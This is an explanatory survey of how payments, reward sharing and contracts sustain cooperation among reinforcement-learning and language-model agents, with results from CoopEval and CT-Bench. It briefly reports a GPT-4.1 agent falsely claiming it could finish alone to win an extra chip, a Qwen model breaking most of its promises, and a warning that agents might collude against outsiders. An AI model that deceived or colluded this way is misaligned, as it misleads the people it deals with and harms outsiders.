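These conditions fit an exchange in which two cooperators each gain two tokens, a lone cooperator gains one and a lone defector loses one. In this dilemma, the token value x must be at least 1. With x = 1.1, mutual cooperation gives each player 4.2, while a lone defector gets 1.9. A lone cooperator gets 1.1, slightly more than the 1 each player gets from mutual defection, so cooperating is dominant. The tokens add reward to the game, raising the total for mutual cooperation from 4 to 8.4.

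Like any fixed payment, a token of fixed value loses its effect if the game rewards grow enough. If every game reward becomes ten times larger, the minimum token value x rises from 1 to 10. Altmann and colleagues note that reward scales can shift when market demand changes, sensors wear out or an agent moves from simulation to the real world.

LIO is also vulnerable to changes in reward scale. In Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could pay at most 3, too little to offset a gain of 10 from defecting. In Altmann and colleagues' test, LIO agents cooperated at the original scale but not after rescaling, while the agents that dislike inequality didn't cooperate at either scale.

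Altmann and colleagues' remedy is DRIVE, short for Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange, which calculates payments from the rewards themselves:

1. An agent whose latest step went at least as well as it had predicted sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the smallest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the smallest difference it has sent from its own.

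Suppose A defects while B cooperates, and their averages equal their current rewards of 3 and 0. A sends 3 and B sends back 0 − 3 = −3. This swaps their payoffs, leaving A with 0 and B with 3. Cooperating now gives a player 2 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, while defecting gives 0 and 1. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the differences by 10, and adding a constant to them leaves the differences unchanged, so cooperation stays dominant without anyone adjusting a token. Altmann and colleagues prove this for the general Prisoner's Dilemma and report that DRIVE also sustained cooperation in more complex games.

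In this example, B's gain comes out of A's reward. With more neighbours, the payments may not balance. If A exploits two agents that each have 0, A loses 3 once but each of them gains 3, so the exchange adds 3 to the total.

DRIVE relies on all agents' rewards changing together. If only A's rewards become ten times larger, A appears to exploit B even when both cooperate, and the exchange penalises A. DRIVE also relies on agents following the protocol, because a lone defector would keep its reward of 3 if it hid it from the others. Altmann and colleagues add that the right incentives do not guarantee that learning converges.

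### Sharing a fixed part of every reward

Agents can avoid deciding about individual payments if they agree in advance to share their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study agreements in which each of n agents keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ rⱼ

where the sum is over the other agents' rewards. What one agent gives up the others receive, so the payments are budget-balanced. Willis and colleagues call the largest s that makes cooperation dominant the symmetrical self-interest level. At exactly that level, an agent may be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so in practice it has to keep slightly less.

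In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2. After sharing, the player bears s of the loss and receives 1 − s of the other's gain, so cooperating is better if

2(1 − s) > s

which means s < 2/3. An agent can therefore keep at most two thirds of its reward. If both keep 60%, a lone defector gets 1.8, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and a lone cooperator gets 1.2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Multiplying all rewards by the same number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the limit, so a sharing agreement withstands the changes of scale that defeat a fixed token.

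More generally, if cooperating costs a player d and gives the others a total of c, the limit is

c / (c + d(n − 1))

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the limit falls from 2/3 for two players to 1/2 for three and 1/6 for eleven. In larger groups, each player gives only a small part of its reward to any one cooperator, so every player has to share more. In a social dilemma with n players, the limit never falls below 1/n, because at 1/n everyone receives an equal part of the total reward and gains whenever the total rises.

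Agents can often keep more of their reward if they share only with those who affect them. Suppose the agents sit in a circle and each one's cooperation helps only one neighbour. If each agent shares only with the neighbour whose cooperation helps it, it can keep two thirds of its reward, however large the circle is. But if everyone's cooperation helps everyone else equally, choosing recipients doesn't let agents keep more.

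Willis and colleagues use a linear programme to find the best arrangement for any such game. Its variables are the proportions of reward that each player gives to every other player, and it maximises the smallest proportion that any player keeps. The constraints require each player to do at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, whatever the others do. In one irregular three-player game, players kept 36.4% of their rewards under equal sharing and 48.7% under the best arrangement. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of players, and solving one family of games took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17.

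Even when agents share enough reward to make cooperation dominant, the resulting split may seem unfair to one of them. Willis and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player's rewards are about three times the other's. The transfers that make both players cooperate leave them with equal payoffs, although the player with the larger rewards brings in three quarters of the total and could reasonably ask for more.

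Equal sharing also fails in games where the total is highest when some players defect. In one example, the best result requires two of three players to cooperate and the third to defect. Equal sharing treats all three alike, so it can't determine which one should defect. An unequal arrangement can, but some players then keep as little as 3/11 of their own rewards.

### Measuring the limit in Markov games

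A Markov game has too many policies to compare one by one, so in 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated the limit by training agents. They first trained purely selfish agents, then lowered s in steps and continued training. Starting with selfish habits makes the test harder. Their estimate is the largest s they tested at which the total reward was not significantly below the best they measured.

| Proportion each agent keeps | Average total in Commons Harvest | Average total in Clean Up |
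|---|---|---|
| 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 524 | 4,289 |

Both games had seven agents, and Clean Up was a larger version of the river game that Yang and colleagues used. The estimated limit was between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Agents could therefore keep less than a third of their rewards, about twice the 1/7 they would keep if all rewards were split equally.

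The estimates depend on the learning algorithm and on five training runs. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, sharing slightly less was also enough, although cooperation took longer to develop. In both games, these agents did best when they shared just enough to reach the estimated limit and did worse when everyone received an equal part of the total, possibly because an agent learns more easily from a reward that depends more on its own actions. Seven cooperating agents in Commons Harvest still collected less in total than one agent working alone, so sharing had not solved their coordination problems.

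In the videos of Clean Up, three agents in one run before reward sharing cleaned the river at the start and left to pick apples as soon as any grew. After training with reward sharing, one of them cleaned full time and got all its reward from the others' harvests.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing didn't help. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which are worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, which are worth 2 in total, divided among all five. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating green ones. Agents trained with all five present from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, while agents trained in groups of increasing size learned to eat more green ones. The low total reward came from poor learning, not conflicting interests, and no payment was needed to correct it. Before adding payments to such a game, a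 designer can check whether a cooperating agent would gain by defecting.

### Leaving the payment to others

When an agent's cooperation benefits several others, each would prefer that someone else pay for it. Suppose cleaning a river is worth 2 to each of two apple pickers, and each unit they pay a third agent raises its probability of cleaning by 1/3. A picker who pays 1 unit gets back 2/3 on average, and the other picker also gains 2/3. The payment is a public good that selfish pickers will not provide, because it leaves the two of them 1/3 better off in total but the payer 1/3 worse off.

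The experiments give only indirect evidence of how learners handle the temptation to leave payments to others. Wang and colleagues prove that a gift in a single round never benefits the giver, even when nobody else could pay. In Yang and colleagues' Cleanup, one of the two agents cleaned, so the other was the only possible payer. LIO also counted only a small fraction of each payment against the payer, which weakens the temptation. A better test would have several agents that benefit from the same cleaner, with every payment coming out of the payer's own reward.

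The same problem arises when agents decide whether to share rewards, because an agent may prefer to stay out of the agreement. Willis and colleagues (2023) give the example of Chicken, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4. A player who expects the other to cooperate anyway can defect and get 4, so it has no reason to sign an agreement that would leave it with 3.

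With three players, an agent can also benefit by staying out while the other two cooperate, as a player can by leaving the public goods game when the multiplier is 1.6. In Willis and colleagues' three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets 1, while a player who cooperates gives 1.5 to each of the other two. If two players share half of their rewards with each other, cooperating is dominant for both, because the pair loses 1 and gains 1.5 whenever one of them cooperates. The third player then defects and gets 4, instead of the 3 it would get if all three cooperated. An agreement that takes effect only when all three sign removes this temptation, provided that no two can make a separate agreement.

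## Binding the agents with contracts

A reward-sharing agreement that takes effect only when everyone signs is a simple contract. Other contracts make payments depend on the agents' actions. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, each player makes promises alone, and one player's promises can undo an efficient outcome that the others want. A contract, by contrast, needs the consent of everyone it affects. Agents under a contract also know the payment rule before they act, unlike learners that pay one another during training.

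### Adding a contract stage to a Markov game

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let reinforcement learners sign a contract before they play a Markov game. The enlarged game starts with three steps:

1. One agent proposes a contract from a fixed set, called the contract space.
2. The other agents accept or reject it.
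3. If they all accept, the contract stays in force for the whole game. Otherwise, the agents play the original game.

A contract θ fixes a transfer to every agent for each state s and joint action a. While it is in force, agent i receives

rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a)

at each step. The transfers are budget-balanced for every state and joint action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose A proposes that a player who defects must pay the other 3, and that B must pay A 1 if both cooperate. If B accepts, the payoffs become:

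| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now dominant for both players. B gets 1, the same as from mutual defection without a contract, so B has no reason to reject the proposal. If A asked for 0.99 instead of 1, B would be better off accepting.

### Why every equilibrium reaches the largest total

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the contract space is rich enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game is socially optimal, meaning it maximizes the agents' total return. We can reason backwards from the last stage. Let V be the maximum total return, and let dᵢ be agent i's return if nobody signs a contract.

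The best joint plan is the one a single agent would choose if it controlled everyone's actions and collected the total reward. Such an agent never needs to randomise, so the plan can name one action for each agent in each state. The contract then fines any agent that does something else, and the fine has to exceed whatever the agent could gain by deviating. In the repeated dilemma with γ = 0.9, a player's reward is always between 0 and 3, so its return from the game can't vary by more than 30, and a fine well above 30 is enough.

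An agent accepts any contract that gives it more than dᵢ. The proposer can therefore propose the best plan, offer every other agent dᵢ plus a small amount ε, and keep the rest of V.

Suppose that some equilibrium led to a total W smaller than V. The other agents can always reject, so each of them gets at least dᵢ, and the proposer gets at most W − Σdᵢ, where the sum is over the other agents. The proposer would get V − Σ(dᵢ + ε) by proposing the best plan instead. This is more for a small enough ε, so the proposer would switch, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

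The argument depends on two details of the acceptance stage. After a rejection, the agents must play the same way whichever contract they turned down. Otherwise, they could punish a proposer for suggesting a good one. And if several agents answer at the same time, each may reject a good contract because it expects another to reject it, as in Geffner and colleagues' veto. Answering in turn avoids this, because the last agent knows that its answer decides the outcome if the others have accepted.

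### The proposer's share

By the same reasoning, the proposer gets the whole gain and leaves the others with what they would have had without a contract. In the dilemma, the proposer gets 3 and the other player 1. In the public goods game with a total of 4.5, the proposer gets 2.5 and the other two get 1 each.

A designer who dislikes this can choose the proposer at random. Each player in the dilemma then expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and each player in the public goods game expects 1.5. In any two-agent game, the random choice gives each agent, on average, its no-contract return plus half the gain. The division is still lopsided each time, so the random choice only helps agents that play often or care only about averages.

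The contract stage also rules out smaller agreements, because a single rejection returns everyone to the original game. In Maschler's example, a player alone can produce 0, a pair 8 and all three together 9. If the players get nothing without a contract, the proposer can keep all 9. The other two could produce 8 together, but they accept because they can't sign a contract as a pair. A designer who relies on the theorem therefore has to make sure that no separate contracts are available, or check whether the division gives each smaller group at least what it could produce on its own.

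### What the contract has to observe

The fines work only if the enforcer can tell who departed from the plan, so Christoffersen and colleagues' proof requires deviations to be detectable. If the plan names one action for each agent in each state, an enforcer who sees the state and every action can easily detect deviations. Detection is much harder when the enforcer sees only results.

Suppose the three players in the public goods game sign a contract whose transfers depend only on how many of them contributed. A player who keeps its unit while the others contribute gains 0.5 and lowers the count from three to two. To deter this, each player's transfer would have to be at least 0.5 higher at a count of three than at a count of two, so the sum of the three transfers would have to be at least 1.5 higher. But in a budget-balanced contract the transfers sum to zero at both counts, so no such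 contract can deter all three players from keeping their units.

The two solutions are for the enforcer to find out who kept their unit or for the contract to send money out of the group. If all three players each forfeit 0.6 whenever fewer than three contribute, a player who keeps their unit gains 0.5 but loses 0.6. Mutual contribution is then an equilibrium, but one player's mistake makes all three forfeit money, and the threat works only while the players can't agree to keep the forfeited money among themselves.

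Most games don't meet all of the theorem's conditions. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024), adds a weaker result for games in which the agents observe only part of the state. In these games, a richer contract space leads to higher welfare, though not necessarily to the highest possible total.

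### Teaching learners to sign

A larger contract space is also harder to explore. A reinforcement learner learns a contract's value by playing under it, and it plays badly under every contract early in training. It may therefore learn to reject a good contract before it learns how to benefit from it.

Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), trains agents in two stages. The agents first play under contracts that the programmer imposes, and learn policies that take the contract's terms as an input. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept, given how everyone behaves under each one.

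The experiments covered the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, an apple harvest, the river-cleaning game and a traffic merge in which cars can let an ambulance pass. Each contract space was a family of contracts with one adjustable number, such as the amount a cleaner in the river game receives from the others for the waste it removes. The proof requires contracts that can prescribe a complete plan, but these only set a payment for one kind of behaviour that the researchers already knew to be useful.

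The experiments compared selfish learners that could use contracts with selfish learners trained separately, learners that could give one another gifts, and a single learner that controlled all the agents and maximised their total reward. The selfish agents earned a higher total reward with contracts than with separate training or gifts. These results support the idea that learners can find and keep a good contract if someone has first worked out what it should pay for.

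### Language models that write their own contracts

A language-model agent can write the terms of a contract itself. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) built social dilemmas in Minecraft and found in preliminary experiments that contracts improved these agents' results.

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. Two of the four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game, with the same payoffs as here. The other two were:

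- **The Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns 2 more than the lower price and the other earns 2 less. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
- **A trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust 4 more units to a partner, who quadruples whatever it holds. Without seeing the investor's choice, the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Investing and sharing brings each of them 10, but a partner who keeps everything gets 20 and the investor nothing.

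In the contract condition, every agent first proposed a contract whose payments summed to zero. The agents then voted for all the proposals they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and ties were broken at random. Agents could accept or reject the winning contract before playing the game once.

In the repetition condition, the same agents played many rounds together and could see the last three. In the mediation condition, agents could let a third party play for them according to a published rule. A typical rule would have the third party cooperate if every agent delegated to it, and otherwise defect on behalf of those that did. The agents proposed and voted on these rules as they did with contracts.

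The table shows average payoffs when each model plays with every model, including copies of itself. The last two rows combine the games on a scale where 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation.

| | All defect | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts | All cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1.10 | 1.77 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 2 |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.44 | 1.5 |
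| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 4.00 | 4.13 | 5 |
| Trust game | 4 | 4.56 | 9.31 | 8.83 | 8.67 | 10 |
| Average, 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 |
| After selection, 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Much of the lead that contracts hold comes from the public goods game, where each agent deals with two others at once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts did no better than mediation, and in the trust game they came third. Reputation, where agents met a new partner each round and could see that partner's past behavior, did worse than the other three mechanisms. It averaged 0.32, and only 0.23 when agents could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

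A good contract makes the final choice easy because cooperating becomes the dominant action. With a mediator, an agent has to work out why it should delegate its decision. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, which helps explain why contracts outperformed mediation in a mixed population. GPT-4o sometimes identified an action as dominant but still randomised to stay unpredictable.

Contracts can bring a high average payoff and still divide it unevenly. In the public goods game with contracts, the models averaged 1.44 out of a possible 1.5, but Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than full cooperation would bring. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude can be overly nice under contracts. Both models' averages are very uncertain because each combination was run three times, but they illustrate that an agent can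 lose by signing a contract.

### Selection for higher payoffs

The last row of the table comes from a calculation of what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and they don't learn during the calculation. At each of 1,000 steps, models with higher payoffs against the current population gain share from the rest.

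Without a mechanism, this process removes the models that sometimes cooperate, and the average falls from 0.07 to 0.02. With contracts, it removes the models that choose contracts poorly or defect when cooperating would earn them more. In the mixed population under contracts, GPT-4o averaged 0.45, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14. As the weaker models become a smaller part of the population, the remaining ones meet partners that cooperate more reliably, and the average rises to almost 1.

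A model's early success may depend on partners that later disappear. In one run of the public goods game, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end. Selection among six fixed models is still a mild test, because it doesn't include new agents trained to exploit whatever contracts the survivors sign.

### Good proposals and bad equilibria

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that contracts can support cooperation among fully rational agents on any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Under their contract, each player who plays their action from that outcome collects M from every other player. If M is large enough, that action is dominant, and when everyone plays it, the payments cancel. With M = 1.1, the contract turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into the game in which both players promise 1.1 for cooperation.

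However, universal defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium. If an agent expects the others to reject every contract, accepting one achieves nothing, so it may as well reject them too. The theorem for Markov games rules this out because one agent proposes the contract and an agent's answer decides whether it takes effect. In CoopEval, all the agents propose, vote and accept at the same time, so no agent can bring a contract into force alone.

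The models seldom got stuck in this way. Except in the trust game, at least one contract won unanimous approval in 70% to 90% of cases, and the agents accepted the winning contract even more often. According to a language model that read their reasoning, the agents justified their choices mostly by their own payoffs and by what others would rationally do, so goodwill apparently played little part.

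Many of the contracts were well designed. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperating at least weakly dominant, meaning never worse than defecting and sometimes better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the figure was 81%, because Qwen3-30B's contracts made mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium but did not make cooperating dominant. The trust game was harder, with Claude's proposals succeeding in 83% of cases and the other models' in 50% to 67%. Since the agents vote, one good proposal is often enough for the whole group.

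Contracts can also complicate a game that needs no payment. In the Stag Hunt, the agents only have to trust one another to hunt the stag. Tewolde and colleagues tried this game as a check, and contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve it for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

### Contracts over a longer game

In these four games, an agent chooses one action and the program settles the payments immediately. In many real agreements, one side pays first and then waits for the other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with CT-Bench, a board game for two language-model agents.

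The players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Seven squares are red, seven are blue, and the start and goal are green. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. Red begins with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue and 2 green. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 plus 5 for each remaining chip, and any other player scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves and leaves ten chips, so each player can score 70 and the pair 140. Wyse and colleagues divide the pair's score by 140 to get the normalised joint reward.

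In the main version, players can't swap chips. One player can promise to cover some of the other's later moves with their own chips, but can refuse when the time comes. For each covered move, the player covering it uses a chip worth 5 points and the other keeps one, so if both players finish, utility is transferred one for one. A covered move can be worth a player's entire score if they would otherwise be stranded.

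The boards come in three kinds. On 20 independent boards, each player can finish alone. On 20 mutually dependent boards, each needs two chips from the other. On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

Before the first move, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. Wyse and colleagues compared three forms:

- A **code-like tile contract** lists the squares that each player will pay for. A separate language model, the judge, turns the negotiation into a structured list, and both players have to confirm it. A program then makes the payments automatically. A player who has no chip left for a promised payment immediately scores zero.
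- A **natural-language tile contract** covers the same kind of promise, but nobody converts it into a list. The judge rereads the whole negotiation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- A **points contract** transfers between 0 and 20 points from a player who reaches the goal to the other player. It is a side payment in the usual sense, whereas tile contracts commit the players to payments in kind.

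The six models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, and two Qwen3 models with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each played against a copy of itself, with instructions to care only about its own score.

| | No contract | Code-like tiles | Natural-language tiles | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised joint reward | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Both players finish, all boards | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
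| Both beat their score alone, asymmetric boards | 0% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| Players agree on a contract | – | 80% | 87% | 92% |

Three of the six models account for the rise from 0.77 to 0.89. With code-like contracts, the smaller Qwen model went from 0.52 to 0.82, the larger one from 0.66 to 0.90, and GPT-4.1 from 0.72 to 0.88. The other three already scored 0.84 or more without a contract and hardly changed.

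The code-like contracts seem to help by adding commitment. In a second version of the game, the players can swap chips on the spot, so neither has to rely on a later favour. The joint reward was 0.81 without a contract and 0.84 with a code-like one, a much smaller difference than in the first version.

Without enforcement, the smaller Qwen model kept 6 of its 102 promises to pay for a move when it moved first against GPT-4.1 on mutually dependent boards. Qwen scored 51.5 on average and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. A code-like contract that prevented Qwen from breaking its promises raised their average scores to 65.2 and 48.5, respectively.

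### Why the wording mattered

On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 79% of games with code-like contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts, even though players agreed on much the same terms in both kinds of contract. Both kinds of tile contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per player, but each player needed two, so the players still had to arrange further help during the game.

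Under natural-language contracts, the models proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under code-like contracts. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason in 94% of cases if it was in natural language and 74% if it was code-like. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on an agreement that did not get them to the goal. The list of covered squares in a code-like contract may make the missing ones easier to notice, though the experiment doesn't test this separately.

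The judge probably wasn't the main cause. Wyse and colleagues found 3 errors among the 1,155 moves it approved under natural-language contracts, each time because it confused a square with a nearby one. But this count excludes any moves the judge wrongly refused to cover.

Contracts in either form can contain drafting errors. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red and Blue, Red first offered a red chip for a blue square, and its next offer left out a red square that Blue had to cross. Blue corrected both mistakes. It also falsely claimed that it could finish alone, and obtained an extra green chip.

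### One-sided payments

On asymmetric boards, code-like tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. Red could have demanded something in return for its help, but in 49% of these contracts both players covered the same number of squares.

Points contracts were far more one-sided. On 39% of asymmetric boards (74% for the Qwen models), the contract awarded points to only one player. In one negotiation, Red asked for 20 points in return for a single red chip. Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18, with no points going to Blue.

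Even after paying Red 18 points, Blue gets most of the gain from the deal. If both take shortest routes and Red covers one square, Red finishes with 65 and Blue with 75, which the payment changes to 83 and 57. Without a deal, Red would have had 70 and Blue nothing, so Red gains 13 and Blue 57. Splitting the gain of 70 equally would give Red 105 and Blue 35, but the rules don't allow anyone to transfer more than 20 points, so this limit determines the division more than the bargaining does.

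Points contracts nevertheless raised the joint reward by only 0.01. They give Red a reason to help Blue finish, but the help still depends on promises made during the game, and the models did not always act on the incentive. Broken promises became somewhat rarer where they did the most damage, on those mutually dependent boards where one player controls the last squares before the goal and no longer needs the other once its own route is secure. That player broke 30% of its promises without a contract and 21% with a points contract.

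### How far the results reach

Both benchmarks use small games with two or three players, complete rules and a program that always carries out payments. CT-Bench also tells each agent its own best route and the other's, to focus the test on bargaining. Most of its games pair a model with a copy of itself, which may make agreement easier. All models except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per contract form. When Wyse and colleagues increased GPT-4.1's runs from one to five, the share of games in which both players finished changed by about 3 percentage points or less for code-like and points contracts, but by 10 for natural-language ones. The ranking of the contract forms stayed the same.

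CoopEval mixes different models and tests more of them per game, but repeats each combination only three times. Both benchmarks tested models that newer ones have since replaced. The newer models may be better at both writing contracts and finding gaps in them, so the results don't reliably predict how they would behave. The effect of enforcement on broken promises is more likely to hold for newer models, because it doesn't depend on either party's skill.

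### Who proposes, what is verified and who enforces

A designer who gives one agent the right to propose should expect that agent to profit. In CT-Bench, Red always opens the negotiation, and in points contracts it secured around 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where neither player had an advantage. In theory a proposer takes the whole gain, so this is well short of the prediction. In tile contracts, opening gave Red little advantage. The proposer's profit also depends on what the agents know about each other. When two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated points on asymmetric boards, Red gained a net 12.9 points if each could see the other's position and chips, and 5.1 if neither could.

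Letting every agent propose a contract spreads this advantage among them, but they then need a way to choose one proposal. Tewolde and colleagues considered presenting all the proposals without a vote but decided against it, because agents choosing among several similar contracts might fail to settle on the same one. The designer can also write the contract and ask the agents only whether they accept it.

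The terms should refer to events that the enforcer can check. In CT-Bench these are moves and arrivals, which the program records. No such record shows whether research is useful or a summary is fair, so somebody has to judge whether the agent delivered. Wyse and colleagues expect precise contracts to do less well in changing environments where nobody can foresee every outcome. Natural language can cover the unforeseen cases, but given how their agents behaved, the designer should also have both sides confirm a list of what the agreement covers so far.

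Checking will sometimes go wrong, and the fine has to allow for that. Suppose an enforcer in the Prisoner's Dilemma catches a defector with probability p and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability q. A player who defects gains 1 and pays an extra (p − q)F on average, where F is the fine. For a risk-neutral player, cooperating is better if

F > 1/(p − q)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, a fine of 1.2 is enough to deter defection. If the enforcer catches only one defector in five (p = 0.2) and q stays the same, the fine has to exceed 6.7, more than twice the highest payoff in the game. If p and q are equal, no fine is large enough.

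The agents must also be able to pay. In the experiments, the program subtracts points from a score, so collection is certain. Outside the experiments, an agent that owes a fine might spend its balance first or stop running. To prevent this, a neutral party can collect a deposit from each agent before play and return it afterwards. The deposit has to cover the largest payment possible under the contract. In A's contract at the start of this section, that is 3 for each player, although neither expects to pay a fine.

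Whoever holds the deposits can also refuse to enforce a contract that harms outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents, like colluding firms, may cooperate at the expense of outsiders. The agents who sign such a contract have no reason to object, so only the enforcer can stop it.

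## Paying the agents from outside as a designer

Under a contract, the agents pay one another. A third party can instead pay them from its own budget or charge them for what they do. This party might be a government that subsidises clean energy, a company that runs a marketplace for software agents, or the programmer of a simulation. Economists call it a principal, and machine learning researchers also call it a planner or a mediator.

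### Bonuses and fines in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A designer who wants both players in the dilemma to cooperate could use any of these rules. The first four rows give one player's payoff.

| | Bonus of 1 each if both cooperate | Bonus of 1.1 for cooperating | Fine of 1.1 for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 3.1 | 2 |
| Defects on a cooperator | 3 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
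| Defects on a defector | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Designer's cost if both cooperate | 2 | 2.2 | 0 |

A bonus for mutual cooperation makes it an equilibrium, because neither player gains by defecting alone. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. Two learners that already defect never earn the bonus and have no reason to change. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example where this kind of bonus turns the dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

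A bonus of exactly 1 for cooperating, paid whatever the other player does, removes the incentive to defect but leaves both actions with the same payoff. A learner may then settle on either, so the designer should pay slightly more, such as 1.1.

A fine of 1.1 creates the same incentive and costs the designer nothing when both players comply. But the designer needs the power to collect it, and agents may prefer to stay out. A cooperator whose partner defects by mistake gets 0 under the fine, although either player could secure 1 in the original game. A bonus can only add to what an agent gets from a given pair of actions, so no agent has a reason to refuse it. If joining is voluntary, the fine should take effect only when both players join, for the same reason as a reward-sharing agreement.

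A designer can turn a bonus into a fine by charging an entry fee. If each player pays 1.1 to enter and gets a bonus of 1.1 for cooperating, the payoffs are the same as under a fine of 1.1 for defecting, and the designer breaks even when both cooperate.

Without a fee, the bonus may cost more than it brings in. Cooperation raises the players' total from 2 to 4, so a designer who pays 2.2 a round to gain 2 loses 0.2, even if each point the players earn in the game is worth a full unit of money to the designer. If the designer also counts the bonus as income for the players, the payment cancels out and the total for all three parties rises by 2.

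*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) measures welfare in this second way in a pollution simulation. Without a subsidy, a Q-learner nearly always chose a fast, polluting action, and the pollution accumulated. With a simple subsidy, it increasingly took a cleaner detour early in each episode, and average welfare rose significantly.

### Promises that the designer never has to pay

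A designer who cannot fine anyone may still change behaviour without spending anything. In *K-Implementation* (2011, first published in a journal in 2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz consider a designer who can only promise non-negative payments. They assume that players never use an action if another is at least as good in every case and better in some.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast one to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The designer wants them to choose different ones, and makes two promises:

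- Agent 1 will receive 10 if both choose the fast provider.
- Agent 2 will receive 10 if both choose the slow provider.

If agent 2 chooses the fast provider, agent 1 now gets 13 by choosing the fast one too and 4 by choosing the slow one. If agent 2 chooses the slow provider, agent 1 gets 6 by choosing the fast one and 2 by choosing the slow one. The fast provider is therefore dominant for agent 1. The slow provider is dominant for agent 2, who gets 4 instead of 3 by choosing it if agent 1 chooses the fast one, and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 chooses the slow one. The agents choose different providers, so the designer pays nothing. Smaller promises would also work, as long as the promise to agent 1 exceeds 1 and the promise to agent 2 exceeds 4.

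A k-implementation is a set of promises that leads to the desired outcome and costs the designer at most k when the players respond. For a single target outcome z in a finite game, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible cost is

k(z) = Σ max [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)]

where the sum is over all players, xᵢ is any action of player i, and z₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions in the target. Each term is the most a player could gain by being the only one to depart from the target. The designer has to pay this amount, because otherwise the player would depart. Promises for all other situations can be as large as necessary, since the players never reach them.

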